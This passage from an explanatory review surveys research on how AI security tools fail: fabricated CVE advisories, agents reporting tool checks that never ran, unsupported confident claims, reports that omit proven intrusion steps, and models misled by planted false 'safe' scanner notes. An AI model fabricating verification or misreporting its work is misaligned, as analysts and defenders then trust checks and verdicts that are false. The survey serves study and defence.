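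The 96% measures only whether the advisories looked believable to the one person who rated them. Of the advisories for real identifiers, 95% were "totally different" from the official text, and none were similar to it. The model therefore made up almost every advisory, whether or not the identifier existed. When the researchers gave it back its advisories for the real identifiers and asked for the matching numbers, it returned the original number only once in 100 attempts. The prompt may have increased the fabrication, because it required the model to fill in labelled fields and write nothing else, which left little room to say that it didn't know.

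These results are now mainly of historical interest, but later models without a database have the same basic difficulty. *HalluCVE*, a 2026 benchmark, tested five models on 1,000 CVE entries from 2022 to 2026. For vulnerabilities newer than a model's training data, the models fabricated answers in up to 100% of cases, often with high confidence. The benchmark also gives each model an overall hallucination index, which combines four signals, including how far the models disagree with one another. The average scores range from 0.48 to 0.82, but because the index combines these signals, they are not percentages of fabricated answers.

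There is some evidence that models have become better at recognising things that don't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests, many of which involved nonexistent components or theoretically impossible tasks. The two oldest models, CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, expressed doubt in only 4% of their hallucinated answers. The study interprets the differences between models as a progression in which models first express doubt while still complying, and later refuse. Expressed doubt helps an analyst who reads the whole answer, but a program that extracts only the identifier will discard it.

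A model with search can look up a CVE identifier instead of recalling it, but no published study appears to measure how often current models with search still get these identifiers wrong. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) had models assign codes from a standard medical vocabulary to phrases in clinical text. Between 18% and 54% of the models' codes were invalid without retrieval (fetching relevant records and adding them to the prompt). With retrieval, the share of GPT-5.2's codes that were deprecated (withdrawn from use) fell from about 4.6% to 0.57%.

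A similar improvement is likely for CVE identifiers, though invented ones are harder to spot. The medical codes end in a check digit, which in most settings was wrong in more than 99% of the invented codes, so a simple calculation can detect them. CVE identifiers have no check digit, so checking whether one is real requires looking it up in the catalogue.

### Claims about material in the prompt

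When the prompt contains the evidence, the model has to extract the answer from it rather than recall it from training. Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation and Encryption*, tested this with indicators of compromise, traces such as IP addresses that can reveal an attacker's activity. They put an IP address into each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs, disguised it in 12 ways, and asked five models, all from 2025 or earlier, whether the code contained an address and what it was. The hallucination rate was zero for Grok-2 and Cohere's Command-R7B, 0.11% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 0.23% for GPT-4 Turbo and 4.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

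These rates are shares of all queries, including those in which the model reported no address. Gemini reported an address in 38.5% of queries, and a defender who blocked every one would be acting on a wrong answer about 12% of the time. Cohere's rate of zero is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the model reported an address in only 22.8% of queries and answered "don't know" 625 times.

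Nearly all the false addresses were the same one, of a kind used only inside private networks. Morales and colleagues suggest that models fall back on such an address when they cannot decode the hidden one. However, Gemini reported addresses about as often as Claude and GPT-4 Turbo, and 38.5% is almost exactly the share of programs in which the address was not encrypted. Gemini therefore probably made most of its errors on programs that the other two read correctly, and faulty decoding seems at least as likely to explain them.

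Adding material to a prompt can make hallucination more common. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had open models write rules for Snort, a program that monitors network traffic and raises alerts. They counted a rule as hallucinated if it contained an IP address that was not in the prompt, or if its description referred to an unrelated CVE identifier or exploit. The hallucination rate was 2.81% when the prompts described the network and its vulnerabilities, and 12.91% when they also included published exploit code.

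The exploit code lengthened the average prompt from about 7,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to more than 58,000. It also contained example addresses, which the models may have copied into their rules. But the code raised the share of rules with valid syntax from about 67% to 75%, so a developer who checked only syntax would have seen an improvement.

The researchers counted only fabrications that were easy to detect. They removed hallucinated rules before showing a sample to ten experts, who still considered only 37.5% of the rules correct and ready to use. The experts' main complaints were that the rules were too general and that their logic was faulty. In this task, these faults were a bigger obstacle than invented addresses.

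In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) found that two Gemini models fabricated no evidence when triaging alerts in a simulated company. The models gave a verdict on each alert and listed the events that supported it, and every event they cited was in the evidence. For alerts about real attacks, 56–68% of the cited events belonged to the attack.

This task was easier than recalling a CVE entry or decoding an address. Each alert came with at most 25 events, so a model only had to copy identifiers from a short list. The answers contained little more than a verdict, a confidence level and those identifiers, which left hardly any room for unsupported claims. The result is therefore better evidence that this answer format limits fabrication than that current models have stopped fabricating. The models also still dismissed many real attacks.

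Even recent models have more room to invent things when their answers are longer and less constrained. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a September 2026 research session with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model produced accurate tables from result files but also made three unsupported claims about the research, including one about what a script did. It stated these claims as confidently as the measured numbers. The author noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents. A single session cannot provide a rate, but an analyst could easily face the same mix of accurate data and unsupported claims in an incident report.

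### Whole agent runs

Rates can also be high in tests where agents work for many steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government AI institutes and offices in several countries. Two models attempted capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text. Hallucinations appeared in 66.4% of one model's runs and 75.7% of the other's.

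The definition of hallucination was broad, covering "factually incorrect, misleading, or unjustified information", which includes wrong conclusions as well as fabrications. A language model separately checked some of the same runs only for invented solutions to the puzzle, and found them in what the report calls a large minority. In another part of the exercise, on fraud and data leaks, human annotators found hallucinations in only 2% and 3% of two models' French-language runs.

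The share of runs containing a hallucination also depends on run length. Hallucinations appeared in 94.7% of failed runs and 47.8% of successful ones. With the standard prompt, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful runs 28. If every message had the same 2.3% chance of containing a hallucination, about 48% of 28-message runs and 95% of 133-message runs would contain at least one, which is very close to the observed figures. The calculation is rough, since it treats messages as independent and ignores differences in length within each group. But it suggests that failed runs may contain more hallucinations mainly because they are longer. A hallucination may also prolong a run by sending the agent in the wrong direction.

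Nearly half of the successful runs also contained a hallucination, so a hallucination does not always make a run fail. One model called nonexistent tools in 2% of runs and the other did so in 33%. These calls fail visibly because software cannot run a tool that does not exist, whereas an unsupported sentence in a summary produces no error message.

### Checks that never ran

Elastic, which sells security software, has built a test of whether models report checks they did not perform. The test simulates an intrusion in a live copy of Elastic's product, gives every model the same 21 requests, and records each tool call and its result. In one request, the model must look up a suspicious file on VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from dozens of antivirus programs. The file's hash (its identifying code) belongs to EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag by design, so the correct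 verdict is always "malicious".

A model that answers without making the required tool call can score at most 6 out of 10, even if the answer is correct. EICAR's hash is so widely published that a model might recognise it from training, so a correct verdict alone would not prove that the model had checked. Elastic also hides the models' names from the judges. When a model writes an automated workflow, Elastic runs it to see whether it works.

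A cap of 6 is still generous for a SOC, where a made-up "clean" verdict could close the alert about a real intrusion. An average score could also hide how often a model skips checks if its answers are otherwise good. Buyers should therefore ask for both the model's score and how often the cap applied.

The software around a model can also cause it to report checks that were never run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 models produced wrong results on general tasks. The rate of fabricated tool use ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. In 469 of the commercial models' wrong runs, no tool ran. In 462 of these, the model wrote its tool request and its final answer in the same response, and the program accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool. The reported "result" was the model's prediction of the tool's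 output.

Switching from this software's interface to the standard method for calling tools raised the share of runs in which Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls from 61% to 93.5%. A buyer therefore cannot infer a product's rate of fabricated checks from the underlying model alone.

The published rates look much less contradictory with their definitions and denominators beside them:

| Source | What counted | Divided by | Rate |
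|---|---|---|---|
| Canale | Cited event missing from the evidence | Triage answers | 0% |
| Morales and colleagues | False address or other indicator | All queries | 0–4.8% by model |
| Morales and colleagues | Wrong answer | Gemini's reported addresses | About 12% |
| Di Filippo and colleagues | Unknown address, or unrelated CVE identifier or exploit | Detection rules | 2.81%, or 12.91% with exploit code |
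| *WildCode Revisited* | Nonexistent Python module | Distinct modules used | About 12% |
| *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* | Fabricated tool use | Runs with a wrong result | 0–42.5% by model |
| Seah and colleagues | Incorrect, misleading or unjustified information | Whole agent runs | 66.4% and 75.7% |
| Abdullah and colleagues | Fake CVE identifier not flagged | Fake identifiers | 100% |

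### What grounding and lookups can catch

Grounding means tying a model's output to evidence that someone can check. Retrieval does this by adding the evidence to the prompt before the model answers. It would probably have prevented most of the invented advisories in the 2024 test, because the model would have had the official description. It can't help if the catalogue has no entry for the flaw yet or the search fetches the wrong entry. The detection-rule results show that a model can mix up details in a long prompt, so retrieval may replace some invented identifiers with unsupported claims about real ones.

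Looking up an identifier after the model has answered is easy and reliably exposes one that nobody has assigned, but it only establishes that the identifier exists. All 100 real identifiers in Abdullah and colleagues' test would pass, even though 95 of the advisories ChatGPT wrote for them were totally different from the official ones. The researchers also gave ChatGPT the advisories it had written for fake identifiers and asked for the matching numbers. One in ten of its answers was a real CVE identifier, which necessarily belonged to a different flaw. A useful lookup therefore also compares the product, affected versions and description with the official entry.

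Checking the format of an IP address is an even weaker test, since the false address Gemini gave most often was correctly formatted. Searching the original evidence for the address works better, unless the evidence is encoded or encrypted.

When a model must cite log entries, software can confirm that every cited entry exists. This check does not show whether the entry supports the claim, or whether the model cited the most important entries. In the earlier example, the 3 a.m. login would pass the check whether the model cited it for "routine maintenance" or for "stolen account". The main benefit of citations is that an analyst can open the cited entry and judge the claim, which takes much less time than searching the whole log.

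A record of tool calls shows whether a check ran, but the model can still misread the result. The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that gave a tool the wrong inputs or misread its output and then produced analyses that looked verified. A program can catch some of these errors by comparing the figures in the answer with those the tool returned.

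Remedies need to be checked for whether they work as well as whether they exist. A package registry or a vendor's list of releases can expose an invented package or update. Ding and colleagues cite research in which generated patches compiled and passed superficial checks but left the underlying flaw in place.

*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report under review can bias a second model used as a judge, and that false claims are hard to recognise without checking the code. Its system instead has an agent trace how an attacker's input would reach the vulnerable operation and, where possible, run a test in an isolated environment. Conditions the agent cannot settle stay marked as unresolved. Tracing and testing provide much stronger evidence than another model's opinion, but they suit claims about code rather than verdicts on past logins.

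### Fabricated vulnerability reports

Open-source maintainers, often volunteers who look after freely available software, have received large numbers of fabricated findings. The best-documented case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its bug bounty paid people who reported genuine security flaws. According to Ding and colleagues, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, reported in early 2024 that AI-generated submissions were increasingly disrupting the project's security work. By mid-2025, about 20% of reports were "AI slop", meaning fluent and plausible text without a valid finding, and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. In January 2026, Stenberg announced that the bounty would end, to remove the incentive for poorly supported reports.

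About three-quarters of the reports were therefore neither valid nor identified as slop. The 5% figure shows how much effort each real finding took the project. It does not measure AI's accuracy, because people also submit mistaken reports without any help from AI, and maintainers may not have recognised all the generated ones. A maintainer may have to trace the code in detail to refute a convincing report that a model can write in minutes.

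A lookup cannot settle some of these reports, because developers sometimes fix a security flaw without requesting a CVE identifier or publishing an advisory. Ding and colleagues point out that a model trained on the code change could report the old flaw as new, and no public record would show otherwise.

The curl percentages are from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about the quality of reports from the models of December 2026. The volume of reports remains a concern beyond any one project. Truesec, a security company, describes a "deluge" of reports written with language models and warns that CVE entries and their severity scores may have become less reliable for deciding what to fix first. It notes that the number of reported vulnerabilities keeps rising while the number known to be exploited in real attacks does not. Many of the new reports could be false or trivial, or more of them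 could describe genuine flaws that attackers have not yet used. In either case, an AI security tool that checks its answers against the CVE catalogue will repeat any errors in it, and a false report that receives a CVE identifier will pass the check.

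## Missed attacks and wrong judgements

An AI security tool can wrongly close an alert about a real attack even when every log entry it cites is genuine. Measuring this kind of error requires more than one metric.

### Measuring triage errors

A triage tool's verdicts fall into four groups. Attack alerts it escalates are true positives (*TP*), and those it dismisses are false negatives (*FN*). Harmless alerts it escalates are false positives (*FP*), or false alarms, and those it dismisses are true negatives (*TN*). The usual measures are all ratios of these counts.

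The sample that Tsegai and colleagues used, with 225 attack alerts among 1,247, shows how far the measures can diverge. The best of their five simple agents dismissed 91 attack alerts, and its published scores imply that it raised only one false alarm. Here it is beside two trivial tools:

| Measure | Formula | Dismiss everything | Escalate everything | Best simple agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (*TP* + *TN*) / all alerts | 82.0% | 18.0% | 92.6% |
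| Recall | *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*) | 0% | 100% | 59.6% |
| Missed-attack rate | *FN* / (*TP* + *FN*) | 100% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Precision | *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*) | undefined | 18.0% | 99.3% |
| Analyst load | (*TP* + *FP*) / all alerts | 0% | 100% | 10.8% |
| Reliability of dismissals | *TN* / (*TN* + *FN*) | 82.0% | undefined | 91.8% |

This agent misses four in ten attack alerts, but a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 93% accurate, with 99% precision and 92% of its dismissals correct.

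The reliability of dismissals rises as attacks become rarer, however bad the tool is, so it can mislead an analyst who wants to know whether an alert was safe to close. If only 10 alerts in 10,000 came from attacks, 99.96% of this agent's dismissals would be right, compared with 99.9% for a tool that dismissed every alert.

Researchers often combine precision and recall in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This agent's F1 score is 0.744. The score weights precision and recall equally, so it is a poor guide where one miss may do as much harm as a thousand false alarms.

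### Five ways to investigate an alert

Tsegai and colleagues gave each agent one alert at a time with no evidence attached, so it had to decide what to search for in the recorded logs. All the agents used GPT-4.1 and the same search operations, but they organised the work differently:

- **Direct-Prompt** makes up to three searches and gives a verdict.
- **ReAct** makes up to five searches and chooses each one after seeing the previous result.
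- **Self-Consistency** runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- **Self-Refine** investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict.
- **Chain-of-Verification** investigates, writes itself checking questions, answers them and revises its verdict.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest and cheapest agent, did best, and the table shows its results. Self-Consistency missed 54.2% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2% and used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt.

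Evidence of the attacks was usually available to the agents. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five agents, but only 32 by all five. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any agent did would have missed 11.6% of the attack alerts and raised 143 false alarms. So whether an agent caught an attack depended heavily on which searches it ran and how it interpreted the results.

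### Why the agents dismissed attacks

Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. An empty result means only that one search had no match, and the agent may have searched the wrong hour or machine.

Finding no records gave the agents almost no information about whether an alert came from the attack. Across the five agents, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. Dismissing these alerts looks sensible because 82% of the dismissals were correct, but 82% of all the alerts in the sample were harmless.

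More searching did not solve this problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Where both ReAct and Direct-Prompt found records, they performed about equally well. Difficult alerts may also produce more empty searches, so the link may not be purely causal. Empty searches account for only 211 of the 602 misses. In the other 391, the agent found something and still dismissed the alert.

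Self-review made the verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones but making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine's false alarms rose from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification caught only 67 attack alerts, down from 121. Self-Refine had retrieved no new record in 74 of its 95 changes, so it was mostly reinterpreting the records it already had. Having a product double-check its own work may therefore make it less reliable.

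The agents also ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, even though a dismissal usually ends the investigation. For four of the five agents, fewer of those searches returned records before a dismissal. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

### A redesigned system and its limits

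Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to build AIDA, a system with four parts. The Strategist plans the searches and commits to a proposed verdict, citing evidence. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records whether each one found records, found nothing or failed. The Adversary receives the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge then decides or asks for another round, up to a limit of three. It can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the search was thorough enough to justify closing the case.

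In one investigation, the Strategist proposed an attack as the explanation for seven mail logins to one account within three minutes, with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, a pattern that fits a mail program reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the minimum, since 18.0% came from the attack. It was correct in 99.3% of its dismissals. It made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. It cost about 11 cents an alert, which would be about $330 a day for a SOC with 3,000 daily alerts.

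AIDA's 94.8% precision would not hold in a real SOC. It escalated about 1.2% of the harmless alerts. At that rate, if 10 of 10,000 alerts were attacks, it would raise about 117 false alarms for every 10 attacks it caught, a precision of about 8%. It might still be a very good tool, because analysts would read about 127 alerts instead of 10,000.

The argument between the agents probably explains little of the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing an alert the Strategist had escalated, so its review removed false alarms but caught no attacks the Strategist had missed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6%, the same share as the full system, with less than a fifth of the text. No GPT-4.1 investigation went to a second round.

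Much of the gain seems to come from the Strategist's instructions. According to these, a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, and the agent should try other searches when one returns nothing. For scanning, they add that the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack. The last point suits this scenario very well, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of a web server. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

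AIDA caught 217 of the 220 scanning alerts but only one of the other five. One of its misses was an alert in which the intruder gained higher privileges on a machine, a much more serious step than a scan. In three of the seven missed alerts, the log lines differed from harmless ones only in the time and process number, so reasoning about those lines alone could not have separated them. Five alerts are too few for a meaningful rate, but missing four of them suggests that the overall miss rate of 3.1% may not hold for attacks in general.

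A second scenario from the same collection of recordings had a wider range of attacks. AIDA missed one of its 20 attack alerts, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. The five simple agents were not tested on this scenario. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the design. On the 300-alert subset, AIDA caught 93% of attack alerts with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B, 61% with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B.

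### Alerts closed and attacks lost

A miss rate per alert can overstate or understate the danger. A scan that sets off 126 alerts is detected if a tool escalates just one of them, whereas a quiet data theft may set off only one alert. Canale therefore counted how many attacks were missed entirely.

He worked alone, using a simulation modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The simulated company has 200 people, 35 log sources and about 415,000 events a day. He injected 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers responding to an outage. Conventional software first combined weak signals about the same person or machine into alerts. The two Gemini models then decided whether an analyst should see each alert.

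Over a day and a half of scored activity, the simulation contained 73 attacks. The conventional software raised alerts for 39 of them, and the models then judged those alerts:

| | No model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Alerts closed, of 59 showing an attack | – | 31 | 21 |
| Attacks left without any alert, of 39 | – | 17 (44%) | 12 (31%) |
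| Share of all 73 attacks that reached analysts | 53% | 30% | 37% |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms. At Kohgadai's average of 75 minutes each, that would save analysts roughly 37 hours of work a day. Whether the time saved justifies the missed attacks depends on how many alerts a team can investigate. A team that can investigate only a small part of its alerts might find more attacks with such a filter than by picking alerts at random, but a team that reads every alert would miss attacks it would otherwise have found.

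Improving the model's input helped more than using a better model. On one simulated run, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks when it judged alerts from the original software and 67% when the alerts came from an improved version that also linked related people, devices and services, with the same number of false alarms. Canale's final design combined the improved software with fixed rules that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Over three runs, only 25 of the 127 detected attacks then depended on the model's verdict, and it missed none of them. On three new runs, it missed four of 23.

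The model still made mistakes. In the first three runs it closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, but none of those attacks was missed altogether, because each had set off another alert that stayed open.

Canale also trained a small open model on the task, using a reward that can teach the wrong trade-off. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to review earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing otherwise. If the probability of an attack is *p*, closing the alert earns 1 − 2*p* on average and review earns 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4. If a miss does a thousand times the harm of a false alarm, that threshold is about 400 times too high. In one set-up, training on this reward still reduced the share of attack alerts that the model closed, from 27% to 16%. In another, which left some attack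 types out of the training, that share rose in all six runs. Canale considers the incentive a plausible cause of the increase but could not test this directly.

The percentages are based on 39 attacks, so the gap between the two models is five attacks. The simulated company is also attacked about 49 times a day, far more than any real company of 200 people, and it records nearly everything its detectors could need, while real logs have more gaps. The finding most likely to hold in real companies is that the closure rate for alerts does not show how many attacks were missed.

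### The same models with and without searches

Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* reported on another 2026 study, in which four models working alone flagged none of the attack cases correctly. The same models averaged 93% in a workflow with a fixed investigation procedure. These figures are right, but the underlying paper describes the models' failure differently.

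In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) let the models answer "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain". In the plain version, a model received an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", with a summary of event counts and the most active addresses. In the workflow, the model first chose from a few prepared database queries and a keyword search. A separate call to the same model summarised the results, and another either gave the verdict or started one more round.

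These were the verdicts on the attack:

| Model | Alone: malicious / uncertain / benign | In the workflow: malicious / uncertain / benign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 100 / 0% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 99 / 1% | 94 / 6 / 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 65 / 35% | 95 / 2 / 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 0 / 100% | 81 / 15 / 4% |

The paper's text states that all the models wrongly called the attack benign, but its results contradict this. Only Gemma always did, and it always called the harmless logs benign too. GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku nearly always answered "uncertain", which was reasonable given a vague alert and a page of totals. In a SOC that sends uncertain cases to an analyst, GPT-5-mini would have missed no attacks in either version.

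GPT-5-mini also labelled every harmless case uncertain, with or without the workflow, so it would not have removed any false alarms for analysts. Within the workflow, Claude cleared 89% of the harmless cases and Qwen cleared 85%.

The improvement is real, but easier to explain than the news report suggests. The workflow gave the models evidence they had not seen before, such as 286 failed logins for one user. The instructions also listed repeated login failures and scanning among the behaviours to look for, and these made up most of the attack. Eilertsen and colleagues ran each model 100 times on both one half-hour of attack logs and one half-hour of harmless logs. The 93% therefore measures how consistently the models recognised one simple attack, rather than a detection rate across 100 different attacks. The researchers call the work a proof of concept.

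### Searching without a clear lead

Triage starts from an alert that points to a time and a machine. Threat hunting starts without one, and models have done far worse at it. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), agents queried databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records with recorded attacks mixed in. They had to flag the exact time of every malicious event, without any hints. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average.

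To pass, a model needed at least 50% recall on every tactic, or type of attacker goal, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models did not reach it on any.

The test counted every trace an intruder left, but an analyst needs only a few to begin an investigation, so the 3.8% does not mean that an intruder would have escaped 96% of the time. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* gives the same model an average "success" of 46%, apparently because it averages over tactics instead of events. Simbian, which produced the benchmark, sells AI agents for security work, so it benefits if buyers conclude that a general model is not enough. Its chief executive is one of the researchers. The results date from April 2026, and newer models may well score higher.

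A later academic benchmark, *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), was more favourable to the models but still found large gaps. It tested how eleven models investigated unverified leads in 370 cases built from 56 reconstructed attacks. The researchers first worked out which of the attacker's actions the available logs could prove. On average, the models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of these actions, but the log records cited in their reports supported only 25.0%.

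The agents therefore left out of their reports more than two-fifths of what they could have proved from their searches. Someone who reads only the report would underestimate how far the intruder had got, and might clean three machines when the logs showed that five needed it. A check for hallucinations would not catch this error, because it is an omission.

### Misleading threat intelligence

Threat intelligence poses a different problem because the material may be muddled before a model reads it. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested general and security-specific models on tasks ranging from identifying attackers to recommending fixes. GPT-5 linked activity to the right group 89% of the time, but evidence to the right vulnerability only 65% of the time. The researchers sorted the failures into three types.

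Misleading correlations arise when a model assumes that things that appear together are related. For example, Microsoft's monthly security bulletins list many flaws at once. When a threat report mentioned the Windows flaw PrintNightmare, GPT-5 inferred that attackers had used all the other flaws from its bulletin in the same campaign. Such an error would move harmless entries up a patching list and delay urgent ones. Models also treated Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool that many groups use, as a sign of one particular group.

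Conflicting sources are more common. After the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange mail servers, some advisories said that installing the patches solved the problem, while others warned that intruders might have left a hidden way back in. A system based on the Qwen model retrieved both and overestimated the protection the patches gave. The warnings were correct, and a team that only patched the server would have left any intruder inside. Human reviewers found that conflicts between reports contributed to about 22% of the cases they classified, and contradictions between old and new advisories to 14%.

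The remaining family of failures involves unfamiliar threats. Attack patterns absent from the training data were a factor in 23% of the classified cases, and models also recommended fixes without accounting for the systems an organisation runs. Security-specific models did especially badly on new threats. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the models' narrower training.

These percentages overlap because one case can have several causes. For tasks without a single right answer, such as writing a response plan, the researchers identified failures mainly by how closely the text resembled a reference, and people checked a small sample. A sound plan worded differently could count as a failure, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of mistake than of how often they occur. The tested models also date from 2025, although a newer model would receive the same contradictory advisories.

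### Deference to scanning tools

Vulnerability review often pairs a language model with a scanner, a conventional program that analyses code for flaws. The model can check the scanner's findings, but it may also accept a wrong one. Liu and Gao (2026) measured this in *Trusting the Tool* with 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations reviewed the code, in some cases with true notes from a scanner and in others with false ones that a careful reader could refute from the code.

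When a note falsely claimed that vulnerable code already contained the missing safety check, DeepSeek's chat model found 64% of real vulnerabilities, compared with 75% when it was given true notes about the same operations. The largest drops were 19 percentage points, for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False claims that the repaired code lacked its check never significantly reduced accuracy, and they raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 67% to 79%.

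The difference seems to come from which claims the models checked against the code. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When told that a check was missing, it looked at the line in question and found the check, but when told that a check was present, it usually didn't look. Yet it could detect most of these errors. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, nearly as many as the false alarms.

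GPT-4.1 behaved similarly in the triage test when it closed alerts after empty searches. Any sign of safety, such as a missing record or a scanner's note, tends to end the investigation, and in security work missing an attack does more harm than raising a false alarm. An attacker who understood this would have more to gain from planting a subtle sign of safety than from an obvious attempt to interfere.

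Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions used to develop the idea, but by only 8 points on new ones, which could have been chance. It worked better to check each note in a separate request and then show the model which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised the share of vulnerabilities the DeepSeek model detected under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, Qwen-Plus, the rise from 78% to 84% was not statistically significant.

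True notes improved accuracy by only about two points. A team that adds a scanner to its model may therefore gain less from correct findings than it loses when the scanner wrongly declares code safe. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, so their figures measure how models react to such errors, not how often the errors occur, which depends on the scanner. The models also saw each function on its own, whereas a reviewer with the whole program could trace where the data comes from. The lesson for a SOC is to verify a scanner's "safe" findings before the model sees them, at least for code that outsiders can reach.

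## Confidence, consistency and declining to answer

A wrong verdict does less harm if the tool marks it as doubtful and someone checks it. This only works if the tool marks verdicts as doubtful in the cases where it tends to be wrong.

### Calibration, consistency and abstention

A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Consistency, or repeatability, means giving the same answer to the same input each time. Abstention means declining to give a verdict and passing the case to a person or a further check, usually because some measure of confidence is below a threshold.

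Suppose four tools each name the group behind the same 100 intrusions, and a SOC accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence:

| Tool | Right answers | Stated confidence | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 95% on all | 100 | 40 |
| B | 95 | 60% on all | 0 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 60% on all | 0 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 90% on 50 cases (45 right), 30% on 50 cases (15 right) | 50 | 5 |

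Tool A could give the same 100 names on every run and still be wrong about 40 of them. Tool B is the most accurate, but its confidence is so low that the SOC would discard all its answers. Tool C is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones because its confidence never varies. Tool D is no more accurate than A or C, but its confidence shows which answers to check.

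The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group the answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The ECE is 0.35 for tools A and B and zero for C and D. It does not show whether a tool is overconfident or underconfident, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also subtracts accuracy from average confidence, which gives +0.35 for A (overconfident) and −0.35 for B (underconfident). Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A perfect score is zero, and always stating 50% confidence gives 0.25.

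### Measurements on threat-intelligence reports

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) provided an early measurement in security work, using 350 reports averaging about 3,000 words. Earlier studies with better results had mostly used sentences or short paragraphs. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 were tested on extracting the attacking group, the campaign's start date, the CVE identifiers of the exploited flaws and the method of entry. In a separate task, the models answered questions about the groups largely from memory.

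The researchers measured consistency by repeating each task ten times with identical input and estimating a range for each model's average score. The ranges were at most 0.02 wide for extraction and 0.06 for answers from memory. A variation of 0.02 is small, although Mezzi and colleagues call the models inconsistent. But a narrow range doesn't mean a model gave the same answers each time, since one that missed a different ten CVE identifiers on each run would have the same recall every time.

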